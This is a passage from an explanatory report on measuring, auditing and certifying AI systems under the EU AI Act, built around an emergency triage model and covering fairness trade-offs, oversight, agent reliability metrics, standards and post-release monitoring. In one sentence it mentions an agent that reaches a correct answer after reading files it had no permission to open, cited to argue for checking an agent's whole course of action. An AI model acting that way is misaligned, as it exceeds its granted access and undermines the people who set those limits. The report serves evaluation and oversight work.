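*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much faulty labels can distort test results. One of the paper's test collections, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of its 50 tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, measured accuracy rose, and the systems' confidence matched their results much better. The systems had looked overconfident because the faulty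 key marked some of their confident, correct answers as wrong.

### Fairness measures that conflict

Better labels cannot remove a conflict among fairness measures. A provider could require that the model have the same sensitivity (the share of urgent patients it flags), the same false alarm rate (the share of non-urgent patients it wrongly flags), or the same positive predictive value, or PPV (the share of its flags that are correct), in each age group. With equal PPV, a flag is as likely to be correct for a patient of 85 as for one of 30.

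All three sound reasonable, but an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy them together if the base rate, here the share of patients who are urgent, differs between the groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2017 with an equation that follows from the definitions, where *p* is the base rate:

false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

The correctly flagged patients make up *p* × sensitivity of the group. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share of the group who are wrongly flagged, and dividing the result by 1 − *p* gives the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-urgent patients who are wrongly flagged. If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but a different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no urgent patients. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved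 a similar result for risk scores at about the same time.

Suppose 300 of the 4,000 patients in the triage test are over 80. Sixty of them are urgent, a base rate of 20%, compared with 340 of the 3,700 younger patients, or about 9%. The provider adjusts the model until its sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups, and the total number of false alarms stays at 360. It can then equalise only one of the other two measures.

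| | Over 80 | 80 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients flagged | 54 of 60 (90%) | 306 of 340 (90%) |
| **If flags are equally reliable** | | |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 54 of 240 (22.5%) | 306 of 3,360 (9%) |
| Flags that are correct | 54 of 108 (50%) | 306 of 612 (50%) |
| **If false alarm rates are equal** | | |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 24 of 240 (10%) | 336 of 3,360 (10%) |
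| Flags that are correct | 54 of 78 (69%) | 306 of 642 (48%) |

The provider has to decide which measure matters most by weighing the harm from each type of error, because the mathematics does not determine it. In triage, a missed urgent patient may die, while a false alarm takes up staff time, so requiring the same minimum sensitivity for every group is the easiest choice to defend. When false alarms do the serious harm, as when a system wrongly flags people for fraud, equal false alarm rates are easier to defend. The provider also needs to record the measures it did not choose. Otherwise, a hospital that later finds that 69% of flags are correct for its oldest patients and 48% for the others might report this as a new bias, when the model had it from the start.

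### Human oversight

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. The override rate, the share of results that staff change, is a poor measure of this oversight. With 100 patients a day, the triage model makes about ten errors, missing one urgent patient and raising nine false alarms. If nurses change five results, the override rate is 5% whether they corrected five errors or made five correct results wrong. A rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody checks its results.

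Oversight also consists of parts that can fail separately. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, distinguish five kinds of failure:

- The provider has not put the planned oversight measures fully in place.
- The interface does not let staff understand the system and intervene.
- Staff cannot disregard, override and reverse a result in the time available.
- No automatic notification reaches them.
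- They know too little about what the system can do and how to read its output.

An average over these five would mislead, because a hospital could score 80% with excellent training, alerts and screens but no working way to reverse a decision. A provider can check most of the list with a yes or a no. It can measure vigilance directly by showing nurses simulated cases in which the model is wrong and counting how many they correct. This may overstate vigilance, because nurses who know they are being tested may pay more attention than they would on a night shift.

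### What providers leave out

Oversight is one of four areas in the list of documentation gaps that Driouich and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, compiled from engineering research and the AI Act. The full list has 20 types: four for accuracy, six for robustness, five for logging and five for human oversight. Several of them would directly prevent a comparison between first approval and later use:

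| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Threshold underspecification | An absolute acceptance threshold. "Better than the baseline" does not count, and neither does a threshold for the model alone |
| Evaluation–deployment gap | Any evaluation outside offline or laboratory conditions |
| Production monitoring absence | A dashboard, alert or automatic comparison for the live system |
| Audit traceability gap | A link between log entries and the version of the system that produced them |

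Relative thresholds, like alarms that only compare one month with the next, are inadequate because sensitivity can fall below 0.85 in steps too small to trigger them.

Driouich and colleagues built a tool that identifies gaps in a provider's answers to a compliance questionnaire and suggests remedies. Fixed rules handle clear answers, and a language model classifies ambiguous ones. They tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts, a compliance specialist and an engineer, had identified 37 gaps. The published rates imply that the tool found 32 of the 37 and reported eight that the experts had not. GPT-4o, a general language model given the definitions and a few examples, found 24 and reported 29 others. GPT-4o identified the right area every time, such as accuracy or logging, but often named the wrong gap within it. Such errors matter because the remedies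 differ, since a provider that lacks a threshold has to decide on one, whereas missing monitoring requires software.

The test is small and covers only 15 of the 20 types. Driouich and colleagues did not formally measure the two experts' agreement. They had already checked their categories against real questionnaires from six AI families, the same number as in the final test, and they do not describe a separate set for that test. The rules may therefore suit these questionnaires better than new ones. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and a current one might come closer. The tool can only check what providers write, so it would find no gap if a provider declared a floor of 0.85 but never applied it.

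The experts found that at least three of the nine systems had no adequate absolute threshold, and at least five lacked either evaluation under real conditions or live monitoring. Nine systems are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but systems with these gaps would fail the comparison with their first assessment before any drift occurred.

### Metrics for agents

The triage model gives the same score whenever it receives the same inputs. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task in several steps, may succeed once and fail the next time with identical instructions. A single success rate does not show this variation. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics, in four groups that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

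| Group | What the metrics capture | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of time and money | Run each task several times |
| Robustness (3) | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches success and separates successes from failures | Ask the agent for its confidence after each task |
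| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are | Have a language model judge the record of each task |

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by taking the share of successful runs *p* for each task, calculating (2*p* − 1)² and averaging over all tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times and succeed in 40 of the 50 runs. One always succeeds at eight tasks and always fails at two, so every task scores 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. The other succeeds in four runs out of five at every task, so its consistency is (0.6)², or 0.36. Both have a success rate of 80%, but only the first agent's users can learn which tasks to do themselves. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

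The robustness ratios also need to be reported with the original accuracy figures. An agent whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.81 when users reword their instructions has a ratio of 0.90, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.54.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence estimates were better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly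 because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

These results cover two benchmarks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The tests also used one scaffold per benchmark, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold could produce a different profile. An assessment of an agent therefore has to cover the model together with its scaffold and tools. If a provider replaces the scaffold, the baseline is no longer valid, even if the model is the same.

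*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's whole course of action, not just the final result, since an agent could reach the right answer after reading files it had no permission to open. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the metrics separate and has assessors set the minimum results before the runs. An assessor who sets the minimums after seeing the results can always choose ones that the agent meets.

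### What harmonised standards would settle

Harmonised standards could spare each provider from making all these choices alone, but most do not exist yet. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025, and the European Parliament records that they missed this deadline. In June 2025 the Commission renewed the request with a deadline of 31 August, which they also missed.

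The one standard that providers can use, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Sources therefore date it differently. The standard makes rather little difference to someone choosing metrics, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says it "changes everything". It mainly supports Article 17, on the provider's quality management system, so following it creates no presumption that the triage model is accurate.

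According to Portail Qualité, draft standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, data quality and conformity assessment were still in development in July 2026. The standard on accuracy seems to be among the furthest behind, because DIN, the German standards body, opened its project for that part only on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. Risk management is further along, with a public comment period in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

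To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on a draft that receives a positive result at the comment stage. They will then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Providers may therefore have to work with a first version that has known weaknesses, and a later revision could change how they measure a property partway through a system's life. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness about how the standards are developed.

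In its request, the European Commission asks for standards that share one set of terms and include testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. The accuracy standard should require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. The triage provider would then have to declare a figure and support it with a sound test, but this requirement would not set the figure. The request allows metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified", but otherwise calls for a range of options from which the provider chooses. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes the planned accuracy standard as not specific to any sector, so the standard is very unlikely to include a floor of 0.85 for emergency triage. For human oversight, the request announces particular requirements for sector-specific rules, but the section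 it refers to contains none.

Dividing the work on standards between separate documents could weaken the link between approval and monitoring. The Commission placed accuracy metrics in one standard and post-market monitoring in the standard on quality management. It instructed CEN and CENELEC to make all the standards fit together, but for now providers have a recognised standard for their quality systems but none for what to measure. National guidance fills part of the gap. For example, the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA has published a non-binding guideline on accuracy for use until the standards arrive.

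### A metric sheet for the triage model

Others can use the triage provider's choices if it writes them on a single sheet before release. The sheet starts with the definitions. Ferrario recommends stating the intended purpose precisely enough to test. "Supports emergency triage" would be too vague.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | The triage system, version 1.0, with its cut-off fixed at 0.30 |
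| Intended purpose | To flag, within ten minutes of arrival, adult emergency patients who need a doctor within 30 minutes. A triage nurse makes the decision |
| Inputs | Age, main complaint and five vital signs from the hospital's records software |
| Connected systems | None during the test |
| Meaning of "urgent" | At least two of three doctors judge that the patient needs a doctor within 30 minutes. They do not see the model's result |
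| Test set | 4,000 patients, 400 of them urgent; 300 are over 80, and 60 of those are urgent |
| Rule for passing | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the floor |

The measurements follow, with the results from the test and from a simulation with nurses.

| Property | Metric | Floor | Result (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Sensitivity, all urgent patients | 0.85 | 360 of 400, or 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | Pass |
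| Usable workload | Specificity | 0.85 | 3,240 of 3,600, or 0.90 (0.89–0.91) | Pass |
| Fairness | Sensitivity, patients over 80 | 0.85 | 51 of 60, or 0.85 (0.74–0.92) | Not shown |
| Fairness | False alarm rate by age | None, for the record | Over 80: 36 of 240 (15%). Others: 324 of 3,360 (10%) | Recorded |
| Robustness | Sensitivity without blood pressure readings | 0.85 | 356 of 400, or 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | Pass |
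| Human oversight | Simulated misses that nurses corrected | 0.75 | 84 of 100, or 0.84 (0.76–0.90) | Pass |
| Human oversight | Nurses can disregard, override and reverse a result | All three | All three worked | Pass |
| Logging | Entries that show time, version and cut-off | All | 4,000 of 4,000 | Pass |

The sheet should also give the reason for each floor. Suppose nurses working without the model recognised 328 of the same 400 urgent patients, or 0.82. The provider set the sensitivity floor at 0.85 to require the model to do better than current practice, but declared it as a fixed number that stays the same if nurses later improve. The specificity floor limits false alarms to about 13 a day among 90 non-urgent patients. It would also have stopped the update that disrupted bed planning, because its specificity was only 0.84.

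Under the rule for passing, the earlier narrow pass for patients over 80 becomes "not shown", because the interval starts at 0.74. The provider can test more patients over 80, improve the model, or exclude this age group from the intended purpose. Excluding it would leave nurses to triage 60 of the 400 urgent patients without the model.

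## Testing, auditing and certifying before release

The triage provider's metric sheet lists its definitions, floors and results on one page. Before selling the model in the EU, the provider must also assemble a technical file, have its own staff or an outside body check it, and sign a declaration that the model meets the law. The file contains the fullest evidence, but few people outside the company see it.

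### The technical file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the AI Act's list of minimum contents. The file must include:

- the intended purpose, the version, its relation to earlier versions and the other systems it interacts with
- the development process, including where the data came from, how people labelled it and which trade-offs the provider made
- the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
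- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups on whom the provider means the system to be used
- the reasons why the metrics suit this system
- the risk management system and the human oversight measures
- relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's life
- the harmonised standards it applied, or its own solutions where it applied none
- a copy of the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring after release

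The list covers nearly everything on the metric sheet, so a conscientious provider will record most of what a later comparison needs. But it does not expressly require acceptance thresholds, though the description of risk management may include them because Article 9 requires tests against thresholds set in advance. The list also does not mention uncertainty, so the triage provider could report a sensitivity of 0.85 for patients over 80 without adding that the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.74.

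The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up a single file for both laws if the system is part of a product that other EU law also covers. Smaller companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The text of the Digital Omnibus published by the Future of Life Institute leaves the design of this form to the Commission, so it is uncertain how much detail on separate groups the form will require. The Commission must also publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

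The file is for authorities and notified bodies. Hospitals receive the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to include in these instructions the level of accuracy, the metrics and, when appropriate, the performance for specific groups. A hospital can therefore expect more than a certificate, although the words "when appropriate" could let the provider omit the result for the hospital's oldest patients.

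### What the test can show

The triage model's sensitivity of 0.90 is an estimate from 400 urgent patients, and another 400 would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* people, it is

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For all urgent patients, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400), or 0.015. For the 60 urgent patients over 80, it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 60), or 0.046, about three times as much. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.87 to 0.93 for all patients and 0.76 to 0.94 for those over 80. The provider used the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups. It gives the same result for all patients but 0.74 to 0.92 for those over 80. The provider should name the method in the file, because anyone who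 recalculates the interval for the older group with the simple formula will get a more favourable lower limit.

Under the provider's own rule, the lower end of the interval for the model's sensitivity must reach 0.85, and for patients over 80 it does not. Testing more patients will help only if the model flags more than 85% of the urgent ones. If it continued to flag exactly 85%, the lower end would stay below 0.85 however many the provider tested. If it flagged 90%, 200 urgent patients would be just enough. But a model with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would, by chance, flag fewer than 180 of the 200 nearly half the time. For a four-in-five chance of passing, the provider needs about 360 urgent patients. One in five of the patients over 80 in the test was urgent, so doctors would have to judge about 1,800 patients of that age.

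The interval reflects only chance variation in which patients were sampled. Suppose the 400 urgent patients came equally from two hospitals, and the model flagged 188 of 200 in one (0.94) and 172 of 200 in the other (0.86). The combined interval would still be 0.87 to 0.93, but the result at a third hospital could easily fall outside it, because hospitals evidently differ. Wrong labels can also shift the result without widening the interval, and so can reusing the test set. If the provider tried several cut-offs on the same 4,000 patients and kept the one with the best results, 0.90 is probably too high. The file should therefore record the result for each hospital and show that the provider fixed the cut-off before the test.

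### Internal control or a notified body

Who examines the file depends on the type of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the rules. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and access to essential services, providers follow internal control, without a notified body. The steps are in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*:

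1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the file.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act and lists the standards applied, but does not have to include any test results.

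The third check could connect the first assessment to later monitoring. If the triage file defines "urgent" by the judgment of a panel of doctors, but the monitoring plan counts everyone later admitted to a ward, an attentive reviewer would notice the mismatch before release. But *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider has to make this check only once. If the provider changes its monitoring a year later, internal control does not require another review. Companies also have reasons to be lenient when they judge their own products. When the Act was still a draft, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) called for stronger safeguards around internal checks and for criteria that others can verify. The final Act still relies on internal control for most of Annex III.

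The remaining area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, as they generally will while most of the standards are missing.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's procedure. The body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical file, with access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model only as a last resort. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, whose annexes must contain the information needed to evaluate conformity and, where applicable, to control the system in use. It then carries out periodic audits,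 during which it may test the system again.

Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, found that some of these procedures include no check of how the manufacturer manages quality. They consider this a serious flaw for AI, because a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. They also warned that, under some product laws, the Commission's Omnibus proposal would allow an assessor to check the organisation without examining the AI system.

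Lawmakers appear to have met both objections. Under the final text, the notified body must assess the quality system, examine the technical file and carry out the periodic audits. But Annex VII also requires the certificate to contain the information others need to control the system in use, and Article 43 does not extend that rule to these products. Instead, the product law determines what their certificates contain.

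The triage model could take either route. If it falls only under Annex III, the provider assesses it without outside review, and the hospital will see a declaration but no certificate. If it is also a medical device that needs outside assessment, the procedure for medical devices prevails under the Omnibus. This example assumes the second route, with a notified body examining the model.

### Four ways to examine a system

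The law determines who must check the file but gives little guidance on how to judge the evidence. Four published procedures give more guidance, and they differ in who does the work and what remains afterwards.

| Procedure | Who carries it out | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The organisation's own staff | Their answers to a fixed list of questions | The answers, with general recommendations |
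| capAI | The provider's own staff | A review of each stage of the system's life | An internal record, a datasheet and a scorecard for customers |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Developers or outside assessors | Measures and test results, compared with criteria set for this system | A written assessment of each risk area |
| Z-Inspection | Usually 10 to 20 experts, with the system's owners | Workshops, the owners' claims and proof, expert judgement | A list of problems, recommendations and a log |

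ALTAI is the quickest of these assessments. Staff answer its questions on the seven requirements, and a web tool returns recommendations. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) found that many questions did not fit the systems they examined. For example, much of the robustness section concerns cyberattacks, but the devices had no internet connection. Nobody validates the answers either. Vetter and colleagues still recommend ALTAI for finding areas that deserve a closer look.

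University of Oxford researchers designed capAI for conformity assessment under the AI Act. Luciano Floridi and colleagues published it in 2022, when the Act was still a draft. The Future of Life Institute describes it as guidance for turning ethical principles into criteria that others can verify. The provider's staff review the design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement stages in turn. They keep this detailed review inside the company and prepare two shorter documents from it. One is a datasheet for the EU's public database, and the other is a customer scorecard covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance. The division is sensible because an engineer and a patient need different levels of detail. But the hospital will learn about the 51 of 60 patients only if the provider copies that result from the internal review to the scorecard.

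The Fraunhofer catalogue goes furthest in tying evidence to criteria. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it for both developers and auditors. They start with a profile of the system, then consider six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor works through the same steps:

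1. Judge how much harm a failure could do.
2. Divide the dimension into risk areas, and analyse the risks in each.
3. Set objectives, and criteria for deciding whether the system achieves them.
4. Document the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the system's operation.
5. Judge each risk area, then summarise the dimension.

The assessor weighs the six dimensions against one another only after that. For the triage model, the floor of 0.85 would be a criterion, the test result would be evidence, and the assessor would have to explain in writing why an interval starting at 0.74 was or was not acceptable. Several dimensions also include a risk area called "control of dynamics", which concerns changes over time, so the assessor has to consider later operation during the first assessment. This kind of assessment takes much more work than a questionnaire. Users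 of the catalogue also have to choose the thresholds themselves, because the right thresholds depend on the application.

Z-Inspection is better at finding problems that nobody thought to measure. In the set-up phase, the team checks for conflicts of interest, agrees on how to handle confidential material and decides which parts of the system and its surroundings to examine. In the assessment phase, the owners explain the system in workshops and make precise claims that they must support with evidence. The experts imagine how people will use the system, then split into groups, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, and each group lists problems independently. The experts then match these problems to the EU's seven requirements and merge the lists. In the final phase, they recommend remedies or, where two values truly conflict, ask the owners to state openly which one they chose.

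A specialist in geriatric medicine on such a team might point out that heart attacks in very old patients often cause confusion rather than chest pain, and ask whether the model receives that information. Calculating the model's sensitivity would not have prompted this question. The method depends heavily on who takes part. In one case, more than 40 experts raised over 50 issues, in such different vocabularies that the team built a language-processing tool to group them. The experts are volunteers, and in past assessments they had no time for code reviews or security tests. Vetter and colleagues developed the method, so their favourable account, based on five cases, is not an independent test of it. They do not offer it as a certificate or as a tool for continuous auditing. A later team could start from the assessment's record of known problems, but would still need the provider's figures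 for comparison.

### Tests that run again when the software changes

All four procedures produce documents that can become outdated as soon as the provider updates its model. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a certification scheme built into the software that developers already use. They developed it with the Swiss certification company CertX and presented it at a 2024 symposium on AI assessment.

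Forster and colleagues began with 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, from which they derived 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", the steps that show whether a developer has met an objective. One objective, for example, is to define performance metrics. The developer complies by choosing suitable metrics for each task, stating the expected performance and justifying the choice. They entered these in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, with each means of compliance attached to its objective. A certifier copies the whole project for each new client and records progress there.

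A second part of the scheme runs the technical tests. It stores every version of the model's code, settings and data. When a developer changes the code or the data, the software automatically retrains and re-evaluates the model, and saves the results with the new version. If the triage provider built version 1.1 and its sensitivity on the 4,000 test patients fell from 0.90 to 0.84, the provider would learn this before the update reached a hospital.

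Automatic retesting can catch changes that developers make but not, by itself, changes in the world. If an outbreak altered the mix of patients while the code and test data stayed the same, the test would give the same result as before. For this reason, the scheme includes monitoring after release as a separate stage. Forster and colleagues tried their tools on two image-recognition tasks, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. These trials show that the tools can run on real systems, but not that a certificate stays reliable over years of use. The scheme also did not yet cover fairness or privacy, partly because there are no generally accepted fairness metrics. As published, it would therefore have no fairness objective under which to retest sensitivity for patients over 80.

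### What reaches the public in the United States

It is too early to study certificates under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it clears for sale. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, examined the summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025. They searched 1,105 documents for words such as "fairness", "bias" and "robustness", and seven researchers then read the matching passages to decide whether they contained real evidence.

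They excluded 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and calculated their percentages from the other 519. The last column of the table uses all 1,105 instead, on the assumption that none of the excluded summaries had anything to count.

| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Summaries with evidence | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noise or missing data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
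| Universality | Tests at several institutions | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Tests with clinicians | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for separate groups | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origin of data and model, logging | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted image regions | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary had evidence for all six principles. Even among the 519 summaries, 128 had no evidence for any principle, so only 391 of the 1,105 (35.4%) had evidence for at least one. Reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while reporting on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Later summaries were no more likely than earlier ones to cover three or more principles.

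The low figure for traceability matters most for later monitoring, because this principle covers the records that link a result to a particular model and dataset. Information about patients is also scarce. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 FDA-cleared devices, in which 81.6% of the reports did not give patients' ages. A hospital could not tell from such a report whether anyone had tested the device on people over 80.

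These figures describe public reporting, not the quality of the devices. The FDA receives much more than it publishes, and a manufacturer may have done tests that the summary omits. On the other hand, Salih and colleagues recorded only whether evidence was present, not whether it was adequate. A summary that reported good results for a few older patients could count as evidence of fairness even if the sample was too small to show much.

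Under New York City's Local Law 144, the figures that employers publish about bias in their hiring tools must come from an independent audit no more than a year old. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the audit doesn't produce a pass or fail result. The figures also may not describe the employer's own applicants, because an audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool.

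Few employers seem to publish these audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the tool. A missing audit does not prove a violation, since the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

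In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on New York City's enforcement of the law. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Requiring detailed figures evidently does not ensure that they reach the public.

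### "Pass" and the figures behind it

Suppose the triage provider keeps patients over 80 in the intended purpose and records the result for this group in the file as "not shown". The notified body applies the floor to all urgent patients as a single group and certifies the model.

| | Certificate | Technical file |
|---|---|---|
| All urgent patients | Pass | 360 of 400, or 0.90 (0.87–0.93) |
| Urgent patients over 80 | No separate entry | 51 of 60, or 0.85 (0.74–0.92) |

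The missing figures matter to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test. In a district with many nursing homes, half of the urgent patients might be over 80, compared with 15% in the test. The model flagged about 91% of the younger urgent patients. If it also flags 85% of the oldest, its overall sensitivity in this hospital will be about 0.88. But if its true sensitivity for the oldest is 0.74, the low end of the interval, its overall sensitivity will be about 0.82. That is below the floor from the first day, even with no fault in the software. A hospital with the file could foresee this and have nurses check every patient over 80 themselves, but a hospital with only the certificate would have no reason to do so.

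There are good arguments for keeping public certificates short. Most patients cannot interpret a confidence interval, and a hospital comparing ten products may prefer a clear answer from someone who has studied all the evidence. Figures can also mislead, since a provider that tested its model on easy cases might report 0.95 and look better than a competitor that scored 0.90 on difficult ones. A competent examiner would notice the difference. Vetter and colleagues note that owners may ask an assessment team to sign non-disclosure agreements and limit what it publishes, and a company that expects full publication may reveal less to its examiners. Publishing the test cases would also spoil them for future use, because developers could train models on them.

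These arguments support a clear verdict and a confidential file, but they do not justify withholding the main results. Publishing a result such as "51 of 60" reveals no source code, trade secret or patient record, and it does not help anyone cheat on the next test. The certificate can still say "pass" on its first page for patients, as long as a second page gives the staff who monitor the model its version, the definition of "urgent", the floor, and the counts and intervals for each group.

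A certificate can also state what the test did not settle. Under Article 56 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a notified body may restrict a device to certain groups of patients or require the manufacturer to run a specific study after release. For the triage model, the notified body could require results from another 360 urgent patients over 80. A hospital with 100 patients a day and the same patient mix as the test sees about three such patients every two days, so one hospital could supply these results in eight months, and four hospitals could do so in two months.

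## Measuring the same properties after release

A hospital that has to supply results from another 360 urgent patients over 80 sees such patients almost every day, but it does not automatically learn which patients were urgent. Before release, doctors judged the urgency of all 4,000 patients in the test set. After release, the model sorts 100 patients a day. The hospital has complete data on the model's inputs and outputs, but usually nobody has judged whether each output was right.

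### What a hospital can observe

| Signal | Available | Covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (age, complaint, vital signs) | At once | Every patient | They do not show whether the result was right |
| Outputs (scores and flags) | At once | Every patient | The same number of flags can hide different errors |
| Overrides | Within minutes | Patients whose result a nurse changed | The nurse may be wrong |
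| Complaints | After days or weeks | The few who complain | Many patients never learn that the model missed them |
| True outcomes | After days or months | Patients who return, or whose charts doctors review | Late, costly and incomplete |

Complaints are especially uneven. A patient who waited two hours with a heart attack may complain about the wait without knowing a model was involved. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote an expert who expected people to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they were unhappy.

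Some requirements produce no live data to monitor. In *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis that drew on 14 audit frameworks, Sewandono (2023) found that performance dashboards can cover technical parts of an audit but do not adequately cover human oversight and societal well-being. To check human oversight of the triage model, the hospital would have to repeat the provider's simulation with nurses.

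True outcomes are the best evidence, but the patients whose outcomes are known are rarely typical. Over ten days the hospital sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent, and the model misses 10. Suppose the hospital learns about a missed patient only if that patient comes back within a week, and four of the 10 do. It will calculate sensitivity as 90 out of 94, or 0.96. If true sensitivity later falls to 0.80, the model misses 20 patients, eight come back, and the hospital calculates 80 out of 88, or 0.91. The dashboard figure is then higher than the 0.90 measured at approval, even though the model's true sensitivity is below its floor of 0.85.

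Treatment can also distort the labels. If the hospital counts patients as urgent only when their condition gets worse, a patient with a severe infection who gets antibiotics in time will look like a false alarm. The provider's definition avoids this because it uses doctors' judgement of how soon the patient needed care. The hospital's reviewers should see only the part of the chart that existed when the patient arrived, because later entries show how quickly a doctor came, which hints at the model's output.

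### Drift tests on the inputs

Since inputs are available at once for every patient, many hospitals will want to start there. A drift test compares the inputs the model receives now with those in the baseline. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. The analyst divides patients into groups, takes each group's share in the baseline (*e*) and its share now (*a*), and adds up over all groups:

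PSI = sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose the patients in the triage example have become older:

| Age | Test set | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | 0.0223 |
| 50 to 80 | 42.5% | 45% | 0.0014 |
| Over 80 | 7.5% | 15% | 0.0520 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0757 |

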